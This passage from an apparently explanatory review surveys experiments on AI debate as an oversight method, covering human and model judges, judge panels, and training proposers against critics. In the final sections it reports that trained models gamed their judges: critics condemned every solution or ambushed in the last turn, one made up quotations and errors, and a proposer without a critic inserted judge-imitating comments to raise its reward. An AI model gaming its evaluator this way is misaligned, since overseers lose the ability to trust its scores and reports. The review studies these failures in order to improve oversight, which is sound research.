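| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | −5.0 | 1.5 |

The proposer's extra speeches in a full consultancy seem to have persuaded the judges to accept wrong solutions. If a study compared debate only with full consultancy, the gpt-oss result would look like a gain for debate, although showing the judge only the solution worked just as well and took less compute.

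The last column comes from a dispute about the scoring. A reader who had worked on earlier debate studies pointed out that, of two judges who are both guessing, macro-F1 can favour the one who approves and rejects about equally often. Elasky and colleagues showed that this effect was far too small to explain their main result on code, and published plain accuracy figures. In plain accuracy, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing on code is 7.6 points, about half the macro-F1 gain, and the gains on the puzzles are about 11 points.

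The same reader objected that a critic who can agree is part of an elaborate grading system, not an opponent. This description is fair, and it limits what the experiments can show about deception, because they test whether a second opinion helps when neither side is determined to lie. Another reader noted that the judge and critic always came from the same family of models, so they might miss the same mistakes.

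Debate also has a second speaker, which might help the judge even if that speaker isn't a critic. To test this, the researchers tried two independent consultants on the code problems. The judge's score changed by about 2 points with the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and fell with the smaller pairing, so a second consultant did not substitute for a critic in these tests.

### People and models as judges

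Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend them. Each human judge chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

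Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. After consultancy, it fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges for this debate condition and 80 for consultancy.

The contrast between the groups is weaker than their changes in score suggest, because the debate group started nearly 10 points lower. Guessing alone would have raised its score from 41 to about 50 per cent. The debate group finished 8.9 points above the consultancy group, but the standard error of that difference was about 7.6 points, and the debate group's final score was only 1.5 standard errors above guessing. The consultants also argued for assigned answers, so the experiment doesn't show how debate would compare with open consultancy.

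Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar difference with more data. They recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 consultancies. Final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy for people with mainstream views and about 5 points higher for the sceptics, though the sceptics' difference could be due to chance.

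Rahman and colleagues also report the consultancy results separately for right and wrong consultants, which shows how much the random assignment of answers mattered. Across their combined figures, judges ended up right in 84 per cent of the 218 sessions with a correct consultant and 37 per cent of the 230 with a wrong one. If the consultant had chosen its own answers and been right 80 per cent of the time, judges who reacted in the same way would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than after a debate. Consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had been right 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which played the consultant, might well have reached that level because it had reference sources to consult.

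Judges were still more likely to keep correct beliefs after a debate than after a consultancy. Only 49 per cent of judges who started with the right answer kept it when a consultant argued against it. Among people with mainstream views, 23 per cent of consultancies turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 9 per cent of debates.

Model judges gave mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments. The table shows judges to which the researchers had given no particular beliefs.

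| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the first and last changes are too large to be explained by chance. Most of these judges probably knew the facts from their training, so debate had little to add and could confuse them. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved clearly after debate, but three other commercial models did not. This result is harder to interpret because a model that sticks to a false belief may be following its instructions.

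Rahman and colleagues had more success with model judges. Models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5 per cent of debates correctly, compared with 69.8 per cent for the same kind of judge without a role. Carro and colleagues suggest that their own models already knew more about the topics and that the false beliefs overrode this knowledge.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a panel would judge debates better than one person. With majority voting, the accuracy of human groups rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent after debate, and with votes weighted by each person's confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These are the highest human scores in the study, but the researchers calculated them by regrouping existing judgements, so the scores don't provide independent support for the main result. Discussion among the judges after the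 debate didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62 or 63 per cent.

Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Among people who judged debates alone or before a discussion, accuracy was 61 per cent overall and 75 per cent when they were at least 85 per cent confident. Just over a quarter of the judgements were made with that much confidence.

Increasing a panel of model judges from three to seven brought no reliable improvement in final accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent during the discussion. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and in panels of identical models, those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. In seven-member panels drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. These panels also had more varied personas,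 so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped. The drop in accuracy among identical models fits the theoretical concern that jurors who make the same mistakes can't correct one another.

### Training a model against a critic

In all these experiments, the judges assessed models that had not been trained on debate. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, and in 2026 two teams tried it on mathematics problems. Each team trained one model to act as both a proposer, which solves the problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution. A judge model's verdict determined the reward, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure progress.

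Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a much weaker Llama model as the judge. They compared debate with two other ways to train the proposer. One rewarded it according to the judge's verdict, with no critic, and they expected this to do worst. The other rewarded answers that matched the answer key, and they expected this to do best. Debate's results fell between the two. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, the methods' results were hard to distinguish, because that judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly.

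The critics learned to exploit the judge by condemning every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The solutions kept improving anyway. Wells and colleagues suggest that a proposer has reason to give its best answer even if the judge will probably reject it.

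The comparison was not a rigorous test, because Wells and colleagues ran each method once and say they worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the proposer alone. Better instructions might have improved the proposer's results. They present the results as early signs of promise and don't claim to show which method is better.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also by Kenton and colleagues, reports a stronger comparison. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on harder problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. Reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores from the judge without doing the task better, was severe in the comparison runs, which had no critic. The proposer's rewards kept rising as its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments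 that imitated the judge, and less than a third of the way through training these appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer kept its accuracy. At their best, the proposers solved 74.7 per cent of new problems with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. Training on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent. Comparing the peaks favours the method without a critic, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The advantage at the peak is less certain than the stated probability of 99.9 per cent implies, because the calculation treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent.

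The ordinary method was not a weak comparison. It did better than two other ways the researchers tried to train a proposer without a critic, which were having the judge choose between two solutions and making the proposer write in short numbered steps. However, one difference between the runs does favour debate. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so slower learning could explain some of the delay in reward hacking. Slower learning is a less convincing explanation for the higher peak, or for the stability after the proposer and critic had apparently stopped improving.

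The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Later it almost never did, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected a solution. Some of its objections pointed to real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the proposer reply made that judge more reliable.

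A further experiment suggests that a more capable critic would not be enough. The researchers rewarded a critic for assessing solutions correctly, and it learned to do so fairly well, but it improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. This supports the May study's second condition, that the judge must be able to use what the critic knows.

It is also unsettled whether the critic has to learn at all. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than having none. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that improving a proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides. They selected the best of many attempts instead of training the models. As Wells and colleagues point out, selection can find only behaviour that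 the original model already shows sometimes, whereas training can gradually produce behaviour that it almost never showed. A fixed critic might therefore be an adequate opponent for a proposer that can only choose among its usual answers, but a weak one for a proposer that has thousands of training steps to find a way around it.
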